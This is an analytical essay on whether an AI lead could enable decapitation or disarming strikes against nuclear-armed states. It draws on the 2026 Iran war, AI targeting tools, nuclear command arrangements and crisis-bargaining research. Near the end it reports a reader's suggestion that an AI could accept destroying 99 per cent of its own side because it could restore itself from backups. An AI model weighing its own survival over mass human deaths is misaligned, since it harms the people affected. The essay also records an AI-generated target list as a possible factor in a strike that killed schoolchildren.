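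Israeli jets took off at about 6 a.m. Israeli time, and their missiles hit the compound about two hours later, at 9.40 a.m. Tehran time. The strike killed Khamenei, who was in a building near the meeting. That day's attacks also killed the defence minister, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the chief of the armed forces and at least a dozen other senior figures.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes from the Israeli side how Israel had followed the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. But Israeli officials could not explain why he was above ground when there were bunkers beneath the compound and American forces were massed nearby. Other leaders are now less likely to make the mistake of staying above ground under such a threat.

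The Iranian state kept fighting after its leaders were killed, and AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) describes how quickly it replaced them. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was injured in the attack, became supreme leader, and a former defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, took over the Revolutionary Guards. By the end of March, Israel counted more than 250 senior officials killed, but Israeli security officials called the regime battered but stable. More militant subordinates had often replaced the dead. Israel also bombed the headquarters of the assembly that chooses the supreme leader, but the members were meeting online at the time.

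The attack did disrupt Iran's government. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, who escaped a collapsing building in the compound, said officials could not reach one another for three days, according to Ynet's *'Everything collapsed'* (2026). He also said Iran had prepared for such an attack and already had a plan to close the Strait of Hormuz. Araghchi has an interest in saying that the attack failed to paralyse Iran, so his admission about the three days is more believable.

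If Iran had had nuclear missiles whose crews needed a new order from the supreme leader, the attackers might have had those three days to hunt for the launchers. If the crews had standing orders to fire if they lost contact, the confusion could have caused a launch.

Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, its attackers could also try again when they missed someone. Israel took a month to kill 250 officials. Against a nuclear-armed state, it would have had to kill everyone who could order a nuclear strike within minutes.

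### What did AI contribute?

The best-documented use of AI in the war is the Maven Smart System, American military software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a 2003 targeting unit with more than 2,000 staff. The system used Anthropic's Claude to answer questions and look for patterns.

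*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, over 2,000 of them connected with command and control. Klare adds that Maven can list targets by category, including senior commanders. That capability is relevant to killing a regime's leaders, but no public evidence shows that Maven located Khamenei.

Israel had a separate, classified AI platform for tracking leaders. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it searched data from spies, street cameras, payment systems and hacked communications for clues to leaders' locations and behavior. Iran had routed its internet traffic through a few central points so that it could cut citizens off, which also made the traffic easier for Israel to intercept. When Iran restricted its guards' phones, Israel temporarily lost some information, but the guards still checked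 their phones after work.

The officials did not say that the platform found Khamenei on the day of his death. The American account credits the CIA with learning of the meeting and does not mention AI. Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026) reports that President Trump said Khamenei had been unable to avoid American "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", but that phrase is too vague to show whether AI was involved. AI may have narrowed the search over many months, and a human source or an intercepted message may have revealed the meeting. AI may also have made no difference to this strike.

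One of the first day's strikes also shows how fast targeting can go wrong. An American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary military finding that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a former base, and that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without enough human checking. But officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also blames faulty old data, but says AI tools were "almost certainly" involved at some stage.

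Whatever part AI played, faster software does not correct an outdated record that nobody checks. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets had been wrong, the United States would have hit 130 wrong places. In a decapitation strike, an outdated address for a command bunker could leave a leader alive and certain that an attack had begun.

### Venezuela, Iraq and the wider record

The United States can also remove a leader without killing him. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS cites reports that they used Claude in that operation too, but does not say what Claude did. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of the government still in place and soon began dealing with the Trump administration. Removing a leader may leave a successor who is more willing to negotiate, as in Venezuela, or one who fights on, as in Iran. Venezuela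 had no nuclear weapons either, so the United States did not have to worry about how nuclear missile crews would respond.

Finding leaders used to be much harder. The United States began the 2003 invasion of Iraq by bombing a farm outside Baghdad where it wrongly thought Saddam Hussein was staying. In April an American bomber hit a Baghdad neighbourhood after another report that he was there, killing civilians but not Saddam. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders had failed to kill their targets. Many relied on satellite phone signals that gave a position only to within about 100 metres. American soldiers captured Saddam that December, eight months after his government fell.

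Israel's record in 2026 shows how much intelligence has improved since then, though technology was not the only difference between the two campaigns. Israel had spent years recruiting agents and hacking networks in Iran.

Past cases give some idea of how killing a leader would affect the regime. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders, since success depends partly on luck. They found that a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014.

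Neither study closely matches a foreign air strike. Most of the assassins in the first study were individuals with guns or bombs, and the dictators in the second died naturally, often after they had time to arrange the succession. Both studies also measure political change over months or years. An attacker hoping to prevent nuclear retaliation needs to know what officers will do in the first few hours after the strike, and there is almost no evidence about that.

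### How can a dead leader retaliate?

The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter to prepare for an attack that killed its leaders. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, from the Asia-Pacific security network APLN, describes a missile that carries a transmitter instead of a warhead and sends a firing order to surviving missiles on land and at sea. The paper calls the process automatic, but the journalist David Hoffman found in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that people were part of it.

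By Hoffman's account, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker could launch the transmitting missiles. The system was meant to let leaders wait for proof of an attack instead of firing on an uncertain warning, because retaliation could still follow if they were killed. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but little reliable information about its present form is public.

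Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, might not respond to a strike like the one that killed Khamenei, because conventional missiles would not set off sensors designed to detect nuclear explosions. Russia would then have to rely on surviving officials and other emergency procedures.

Each new British prime minister handwrites instructions to the commanders of the four missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, using the commander's own judgement and joining an allied navy. British crews do not need a code from London to fire, so they could still launch their missiles if the prime minister were killed.

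An attacker would not know whether the letters contain an order to retaliate. Even if it thought the chance was only one in four, it would risk a strike with about 40 warheads from the submarine on patrol.

A third method is pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leader is dead or out of contact. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders this authority in case an attack left them unable to reach him. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the arrangement. Pre-delegation makes decapitation much less useful, but a commander could also start a nuclear war by mistaking a broken radio link for the result of an attack.

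None of these arrangements needs advanced AI. A lagging state may protect its deterrent better by leaving a written order with a trusted officer than by building its leader another expensive bunker.

### What North Korea's law and constitution say

In May 2026, news reports mistakenly presented an older North Korean law as part of the country's new constitution. They said North Korea had changed the constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if a foreign power killed Kim Jong Un. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* relayed the story from the *Telegraph*, and Aris (2026) repeated it in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*.

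Article 3 of the nuclear forces law that North Korea passed in September 2022 requires that, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance (quoted in Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) also attributes automatic use to the 2022 law.

Article 89 of the revised constitution contains no such requirement. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates it alongside the article it replaced. The new text gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The old text mentioned only the armed forces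 in general. The Korea Times (2026) also reported the power to delegate.

Analysts disagree about how new this power is. The Institute for the Study of War says that North Korea had never mentioned delegation before. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says that the constitution probably just makes existing plans public and that the 2022 law already covered them. But 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) found no sign in that law that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The published wording supports the Institute's view, though Kim could have given secret instructions years earlier.

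"Automatic" probably does not mean that a computer decides. The 2022 law also set up a command body to help Kim make the decision and carry it out, and according to *Through a Glass*, the most likely arrangement is a prepared order to fire available weapons at chosen targets. Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's nuclear forces, suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that a senior official might authorise the strike. APLN expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter in the long run.

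The law also allows Kim to fire first. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists an imminent strike on the leadership, even a non-nuclear one, among the law's conditions for nuclear use. APLN describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak, so Kim might have to rely on troop movements and rumours to judge whether an attack was coming. Massing aircraft for a strike on Kim, as the United States massed them near Iran, could provoke the launch the attacker was trying to prevent.

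The Russian historian Andrei Lankov told The News International that "Iran was the wake-up call" for North Korea. North Korea's parliament met to revise the constitution in March, within weeks of Khamenei's death, which fits his view. But *Quick Take* suggests the published text combines changes made at several sessions since 2021, so the delegation clause may be older than the war.

### Is a one-man regime easier to disable?

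North Korea looks like an ideal target for decapitation because Kim Jong Un controls so much. In *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, a study for the US Defense Department, Smith and Bernstein (2022) call him a possible "single point of failure", but they also describe five ways he could arrange for retaliation if he were killed.

| Arrangement | Who acts if Kim dies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
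| Automatic | Crews carry out an order that he prepared | He may die before the order goes out |
| Succession | A named political heir takes command | The heir may become a rival, or prefer survival to retaliation |
| Delegation | Commanders carry out a decision he has already made, with some discretion | He may die before making it |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may fire if they lose contact | A mistaken or unauthorised launch |
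| Mixed | Front-line units have some authority over short-range weapons, but only Kim controls long-range ones | Killing him could still disable the weapons that threaten American cities |

A leader who fears a coup has good reason to keep warheads apart from missiles, under separate organisations. This protects him from his generals but helps a foreign attacker, who can bomb the storage sites or the roads between them. Assembling the weapons takes time and gives the attacker warning. Smith and Bernstein add that crews who rarely handle complete weapons may make mistakes in a war. A regime dominated by one leader is therefore more vulnerable in peacetime, even if its missiles are just as good as other states'.

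Kim can reduce this weakness by sending out complete weapons and giving commanders authority to use them, but then he has to trust those commanders. He has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, which Smith and Bernstein take as a sign of distrust.

Every nuclear state faces a trade-off between surviving decapitation and keeping control. Suppose Kim gave 20 commanders authority to fire, and each had a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis. The chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 18 per cent. If only Kim could give the order, that danger would almost disappear, but killing him might disable the whole force.

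Naming one heir would only partly protect the deterrent. The heir would have to stay away from Kim, have a separate command post and know how to run the nuclear forces, and crews would have to know in advance that the heir's orders were genuine. Even then, the United States could try to kill both Kim and the heir, or offer the heir safety in return for holding fire. The delegation allowed by Article 89 has a similar weakness if the members of the nuclear command organisation shelter in the same bunker as Kim.

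AI could make a personal regime more vulnerable by helping an attacker track Kim and his guards, relatives and likely successors. But it could not reliably show whether he had already given a general permission to fire. He could give it by word of mouth on the day of the attack and withdraw it a week later. Smith and Bernstein expect him to loosen control when he fears a foreign strike and tighten it when he fears rivals at home.

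Some interviewees suggested an even more dangerous arrangement for North Korea's future missile submarines, in which captains would fire unless they received an order not to. Killing Kim or cutting his communications would then cause a launch instead of preventing one. Others thought Kim would find this too risky.

An attack on Kim would be most likely to prevent retaliation in peacetime, before he had dispersed weapons or given commanders authority to use them. The attacker would still have to destroy or seize the weapons before a successor took control of them. If Kim had already delegated authority, his death would remove the person best placed to order a ceasefire, and rival factions might each end up with nuclear weapons.

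## How complete would a disarming strike have to be?

No single military method would reliably disarm a nuclear-armed state, so an attacker would have to combine several and decide whether it could accept the remaining risk. That risk could be fairly small if everything worked as designed, but a single mistake could affect every part of the attack at once. Specialists also disagree about how much damage from surviving warheads would be enough to deter a leader.

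### Ninety-nine per cent against 100 launchers

Suppose the lagging state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher before it fires. These figures are invented, and the 99 per cent is far higher than any rate Israel achieved against Iranian launchers in 2025. The attacker would still have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of destroying all 100.

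Now suppose missile defences stop 90 per cent of the warheads that survive. A launcher can hit the attacker's territory only if it survives the strike, a 1 per cent chance, and its warhead gets past the defences, a 10 per cent chance. Together, that is a chance of one in 1,000 per launcher. For n launchers, the chance that nothing lands is:

P = (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)ⁿ

| Launchers | Chance that the strike destroys them all | Chance that nothing lands, with defences |
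|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | 2% | 67% |

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) also states the goal of a missile shield as a probability that no warhead gets through. This standard is demanding because, with 100 launchers, an average of only 0.1 warheads would land, but the attacker would still have a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

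The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the strike had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, instead of 99 per cent, the chance that no warhead lands would fall from 90 to 61 per cent. If the chance of destroying each launcher stayed at 99 per cent but each missile carried four warheads, the chance that none lands would be about 71 per cent.

### When one mistake affects every shot

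The calculation assumes that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others. But the attacker would use the same sensors, software and weapons against many launchers, so a single fault could let a large part of the arsenal survive.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that decoys fool the attacker's main sensor, and that if they do, the strike destroys only half of the 100 launchers. Fifty warheads would then survive, and about five would get through the defences. The overall chance that no warhead lands would fall from 90 to 81 per cent, and the average number landing would rise almost sixfold, to 0.59.

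An undiscovered base would be worse. If the attacker destroyed all 100 known launchers but had not found another ten, it would have a 65 per cent chance of being hit at least once, even if its defences stopped nine in ten warheads.

Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records that American planners assumed Cuba had about 48 Soviet missiles but had located only about 30. General Taylor's offer to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles would therefore have destroyed about 27 and left about 21. The planners somewhat overestimated the total, but they knew they had not found every missile, whereas an attacker relying on AI to search for launchers might not know that it had missed some.

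Shared faults can also go undetected in weapons that have passed tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a battery problem that apparently affected every American homeland interceptor but had not shown up in earlier, easier tests. Darby, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the reliability limits for American nuclear weapons assume that each weapon fails independently, although ageing may damage many in the same way. The lagging state's missiles could also share a fault, but an attacker could hardly count on it.

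### Warheads in storage and plutonium in vaults

Destroying every launcher might still not disarm a state. In *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, Boyd (2016) argues that an attacker would also have to destroy the warheads in storage and the material to make more. He cites an estimate that China has about 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, much of it presumably already in warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so a strike that missed 1 per cent of this plutonium would leave enough for two.

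A surviving government could spend weeks or months building a crude bomb and smuggling it to its target. Iran's missing uranium shows that nuclear material can survive two bombing campaigns. But the victim would have to do this while the attacker watched for it and kept bombing. Boyd also accepts that the victim might decide not to retaliate, for fear that the attacker would then destroy its cities. The possibility of delayed retaliation makes it hard to prove that a state has been disarmed, but it deters an attacker less than a submarine at sea does.

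### Is losing two cities different from losing twenty?

Theorists of mutual vulnerability think that once each side can devastate the other, it hardly matters how many weapons each has. Robert Jervis, a leading member of this school, accepts in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that one side might come out of a nuclear war less badly damaged, but he thinks the important question is whether even that side would regret having fought. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, believed that political leaders would see the loss of a single city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder.

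Advocates of damage limitation reply that leaders have a duty to save as many people as they can. Arms Control Wonk (2018) quotes an extreme version from 1980, in which Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that a good offensive strategy and defences could hold American deaths to about 20 million, and that this would make American threats more believable. The National Security Archive describes a secret 1961 briefing at which Kennedy heard that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. Saving tens of millions of people would be a huge achievement, but 20 million deaths would still be by far the worst disaster in American history.

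Boyd cites US spending to prevent a single terrorist bomb as evidence for Bundy's view. The United States has helped install radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and has about 1,400 detectors at its own ports. Boyd infers that any state able to explode one bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States. He considers the objection that leaders might accept more risk to protect a vital interest than they would in ordinary times.

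The best evidence for the other side is what nuclear-armed states build. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press observes that almost all of them have rejected the idea that a small, vulnerable arsenal is enough. China was the main exception, and it is now building a larger and less vulnerable force. Boyd answers that rivalry between armed services and domestic politics drove much of the growth in the American and Soviet arsenals. These pressures explain the tens of thousands of Cold War warheads better than they explain why Britain, with a much smaller arsenal, always keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea.

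Lieber and Press, who want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons, also argue that countries have taken risks worse than the loss of a city when they started wars, including both world wars. Boyd replies that they have to rely on examples from before nuclear weapons existed.

Matthew Kroenig, who wrote *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, and Charles Glaser debated whether having more warheads helps a state in a crisis in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019). Kroenig had studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads tended to get its way. Glaser objected that several of these crises, such as the one over Angola in 1975, were too minor for nuclear weapons to matter. The most serious American–Soviet crises happened before the Soviet Union could be sure of destroying the United States, so they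 cannot show whether warhead numbers matter after that point. Kroenig replied that studying only the crises that became dangerous would leave out those in which the weaker side gave way early. He also pointed out that American officials still worried about the nuclear balance when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 weapons.

Glaser mainly argues that counting the dead in each city underestimates the damage from a large attack. After tens of explosions in major cities, ports and power systems, the whole economy might collapse, and another hundred explosions would add little. Kroenig asked why the damage should level off at that point, since millions of people would still be alive for a government to protect. Neither could settle the question, because Glaser knew of no thorough public study of how the damage grows with the size of the attack.

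The two men disagree much less about small attacks. Glaser accepts that ten warheads would do far more harm than one, and that the United States would be in a stronger position if it could destroy most of a small North Korean force. So even on his view, an AI lead that cut retaliation from 20 warheads to two would matter a great deal. It would matter much more than a lead that cut retaliation from 1,000 warheads to 100, though both are 90 percent reductions.

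### Would a president believe the AI?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. Even if he did, he might not be confident enough to attack, because nobody could test the whole operation first. Winter-Levy added that the attack might involve hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

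Analysts could test some of the AI's work. Every day it could predict where known launchers would be the next morning, and analysts could check the predictions against new satellite pictures. After thousands of correct predictions, a president would have good reason to believe the next one. But this record would cover only the launchers that analysts could check, so it wouldn't show whether the AI had missed a hidden base.

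The attacker could not build a similar record for the strike itself. It would need about 300 consecutive successful, realistic trials to be 95 per cent confident that the strike would destroy a launcher at least 99 per cent of the time.

A president might also misunderstand the number. Taylor's offer in 1962 covered only the known missiles, but CIA director John McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962), another record of the same meeting, says that he and the defence secretary could not guarantee the destruction of all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". If each of the 30 known missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 would be only 4 per cent. A reader of McCone's record could easily have thought that the chance of complete success was 90 per cent.

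### Fallout, smoke and the victim's allies

Fallout from its own weapons could also harm the attacker. Suppose it exploded 680 warheads at ground level, two for each Chinese silo, with an average yield of 300 kilotons. Their combined yield, about 200 megatons, would be nearly half that of all atmospheric nuclear tests. Most of the fallout would land in China, but the prevailing winds could carry some of it east to South Korea and Japan, which are American allies. A little would reach North America. In 1976, fallout from a single Chinese test turned up in milk in the eastern United States. Accurate weapons that explode high above their targets would avoid most of this fallout.

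Smoke could kill many more people than fallout if cities burned. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled the effects in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022). In their smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities. Soot high in the atmosphere then blocks sunlight, and within five years the world produces about 7 per cent fewer food calories. They estimate that a larger war between the two countries could starve more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion.

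These estimates are disputed. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock and others objected that the simulated city contained too little to burn. A 2025 study by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found large uncertainties about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

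A strike on silos in China's deserts would produce far less smoke than these models assume, because there is little there to burn. The risk would be greater if the attacker also hit ports, airfields and command posts near cities, or if the victim's surviving missiles set fire to the attacker's cities. Press expects that attackers will soon be able to use mostly conventional weapons against nuclear forces. That would eliminate most of the strike's fallout and smoke, and so remove one reason not to attack.

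Other nuclear powers would also have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. American land-based missiles aimed at North Korea or China would fly over Russia, which has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 2024. Firing from submarines in the Pacific could avoid Russian territory, but Russia might still fear that it was next. A 5 per cent chance that an ally of the victim would retaliate would lower the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed in the original example from 90 to 86 per cent.

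### Which leaders would take the risk?

A leader who expected to be attacked anyway would have the strongest reason to strike. Press stresses that deterrence has to work even in an intense crisis or a war, and against an angry and desperate enemy.

The original example shows how much this fear could matter. If the attacker strikes first, 0.1 warheads land on average, and there is a 10 per cent chance of at least one hit. If it waits and the lagging state fires all 100 warheads, the defences stop 90 and ten land. A leader who wanted to minimise the average number of hits would strike if they thought the chance of such an attack was above 1 per cent. A leader who thought one hit as intolerable as ten would strike only if they thought the chance was above about 10 per cent. Allowing for the fooled sensor raises the two thresholds to about 6 and 19 per cent. None of these thresholds accounts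 for the people the strike would kill in the lagging state.

The damage-limitation view therefore makes striking first look sensible much earlier in a crisis. The lagging state's leaders can make the same calculation, and if they expect a strike, they have more reason to fire first. This in turn gives the leading state more reason to fear an attack.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that authoritarian leaders would accept heavier losses than democratic ones, who would want to be almost certain of escaping retaliation. Mao Zedong, for example, said in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be destroyed. But he became more cautious when the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969. Democratic voters may also restrain their leaders less than people assume. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino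 found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the survey is weak evidence of how much risk Americans would accept for themselves.

Automation might make any leader more willing to gamble. If machines did most of the work, a government would no longer need its citizens to run its factories and army, and leaders in safe bunkers might care less about losing them. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild from the rest. The author thought the greater danger was that leaders would take bigger risks in disputes over resources and territory, and accidentally start a nuclear war.

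This argument assumes that the automated economy would survive better than the people. Software is easy to copy and scatter, but chip factories, power stations and large data centres are expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. A few dozen warheads aimed at them might do more lasting damage to an automated economy than to one that relied on human workers. Leaders also value their citizens for reasons other than their labour, and most leaders have families and hope to stay in power. Automation would therefore increase the temptation to risk a disarming strike mainly for a government that no longer depended on its people's consent and had spread its machines widely enough for them to survive retaliation.

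## Could threats alone make a nuclear-armed regime give way?

A leading state might get what it wanted by threatening a disarming strike instead of carrying one out. It could also pressure the regime by raising the risk of nuclear war in a crisis, even if the regime could retaliate. Nuclear-armed states have rarely used such threats to extract concessions, and most of their attempts have failed. A large AI lead would probably make threats more effective over matters of moderate importance to the regime. They would be least effective when the regime's survival was at stake, because leaders who expect to lose everything by giving in have little reason to do so.

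### A contest in accepting risk

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would also devastate the state that makes the threat. Thomas Schelling's solution, called brinkmanship, was for the state to take steps that might lead to war by accident or through loss of control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, because both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to reduce the risk.

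The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into a formal model, which he set out in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). The two sides take turns either to give way or to raise the shared risk of disaster. In its simplest form, each side has a limit:

Highest acceptable risk = cost of giving way ÷ cost of nuclear war

Both costs are measured against the outcome in which that side gets what it wants. The figures in this table are invented.

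| Side | Cost of giving way | Cost of war | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Leading state, if it can cut the damage by 90% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Regime facing a minor demand | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Regime facing a serious demand | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Regime facing its own end | 150 | 200 | 75% |

Damage limitation would let the leading state accept ten times as much risk. It could then outlast the regime over anything the two sides valued equally, but not over something the regime valued more than ten times as highly. The regime would probably value keeping its whole arsenal that much more than the leading state valued removing it, unless the leading state also had something enormous at stake.

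If each side knew how much risk the other would accept, the side willing to accept less would give way at once and there would be no crisis. In Powell's model, crises happen because each side is unsure how far the other will go. The side willing to accept more risk can still lose if it overestimates how much its rival will accept.

### Do states with more nuclear weapons win?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a war and can therefore accept more risk. This would explain why such states tended to win the 20 crises he studied.

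*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, seemed to find the opposite. It examined more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state tried to make another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. In the data Sechser and Fuhrmann used for a later book, nuclear-armed states made 50 such threats and succeeded with 10.

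Kroenig (2013) wrote on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that Sechser and Fuhrmann's results were too strange to trust, because having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a state's chance of success in 10 of their 29 statistical models. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that in Kroenig's own 20 crises, states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents had won at a similar rate to states with fewer.

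Kroenig's result may depend partly on how he counted crises. His analysis compares pairs of states, so a crisis involving three or four nuclear powers counts more than once, and the 20 crises become 26 disputes. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that his result did not hold under other reasonable analytical choices. Their own results suggested that the real advantage was an assured second strike. If they are right, the leading state would gain more from taking away a regime's second strike than from adding to its own arsenal.

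The two original studies also measure different things. Sechser explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats* that the crisis data Kroenig used do not separate compellence from deterrence. For example, the Soviet Union demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed. A study of crises could record that as an American victory, while a study of compellence would record it as a Soviet failure. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything from a rival. The Stimson Center paper argues that supporters of superiority overlook this difference and treat weapons meant for deterrence as tools for extracting concessions.

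Downes and Glaser (2024) found in *Compelling with the Bomb* that only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states included a nuclear threat of any kind. The United States and its allies, for example, relied on conventional forces when they threatened Haiti and Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

Downes and Glaser searched for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat. They found ten and judged that three had plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

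Even the successes were limited. Japan had no nuclear weapons, and China agreed only to talk. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but in return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. None of the ten threats demanded that a nuclear-armed state give up its arsenal or its government, so none directly tested whether a threat could achieve either.

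The record may also leave out regimes that gave way before a crisis began. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin argue in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) that a state with far fewer weapons will usually concede early unless conceding would also threaten its existence, so the weaker states that do end up in a crisis are unusually determined. In their data, superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but not when they are very unequal. Downes and Glaser doubt that early concessions are common, because any large one would be easy to notice and they know of none.

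This disagreement matters because the leading and lagging states would be very unequal. If Fanlo and Sukin are right, an AI lead would bring many quiet concessions on lesser matters and a few extremely dangerous crises over survival. But *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* finds that a larger arsenal does not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis, so weaker states may be harder to intimidate than this argument implies.

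### Surrender without a shot

These studies mostly compare arsenals. In Pimpale's scenario, a regime gives in because the leading state has openly built the means to disarm it.

States without nuclear weapons have sometimes surrendered to threats. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, accepted German occupation after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Denmark gave up within hours of the German invasion in 1940. But Japan did not surrender in 1945 until the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had entered the war. American officials had considered demonstrating the bomb first, but their scientific advisers could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

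Downes and Glaser's theory gives some support to Pimpale's scenario. They argue that a nuclear advantage matters most when it comes as a surprise, because the target entered the dispute without taking it into account. Their clearest example is Japan, which did not know the United States had the bomb. A regime that suddenly learned its submarines were visible would be in a similar position, because it would have chosen its policies believing they were hidden.

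The regime would first have to believe that the capability worked. The leading state could demonstrate this by directing sonar at a missile submarine every day for a month, or by sending the regime photographs of its launchers in their hiding places. But only the regime would know how many weapons it really had. If the leading state gave the locations of 99 launchers and the regime had 100, the regime would know that it could still retaliate.

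The regime would also have to believe that the leading state would attack. Suppose that a failed strike would harm the leading state 200 times as much as winning a minor demand would benefit it. A strike over that demand would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 0.5 per cent. If the chance of failure were 10 per cent, the demand would have to be worth at least 20 times as much. The regime's advisers could make the same calculation and dismiss a threat over a minor matter as a bluff, even if they thought the strike would probably work.

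A regime might also refuse to obey even if it believed the threat. Winter-Levy noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States had a huge technological advantage over North Vietnam and the Taliban but failed to impose its will on either. Neither faced a serious threat of nuclear attack, so these wars are better evidence of the limits of conventional superiority than of how leaders would respond to a threat to disarm them.

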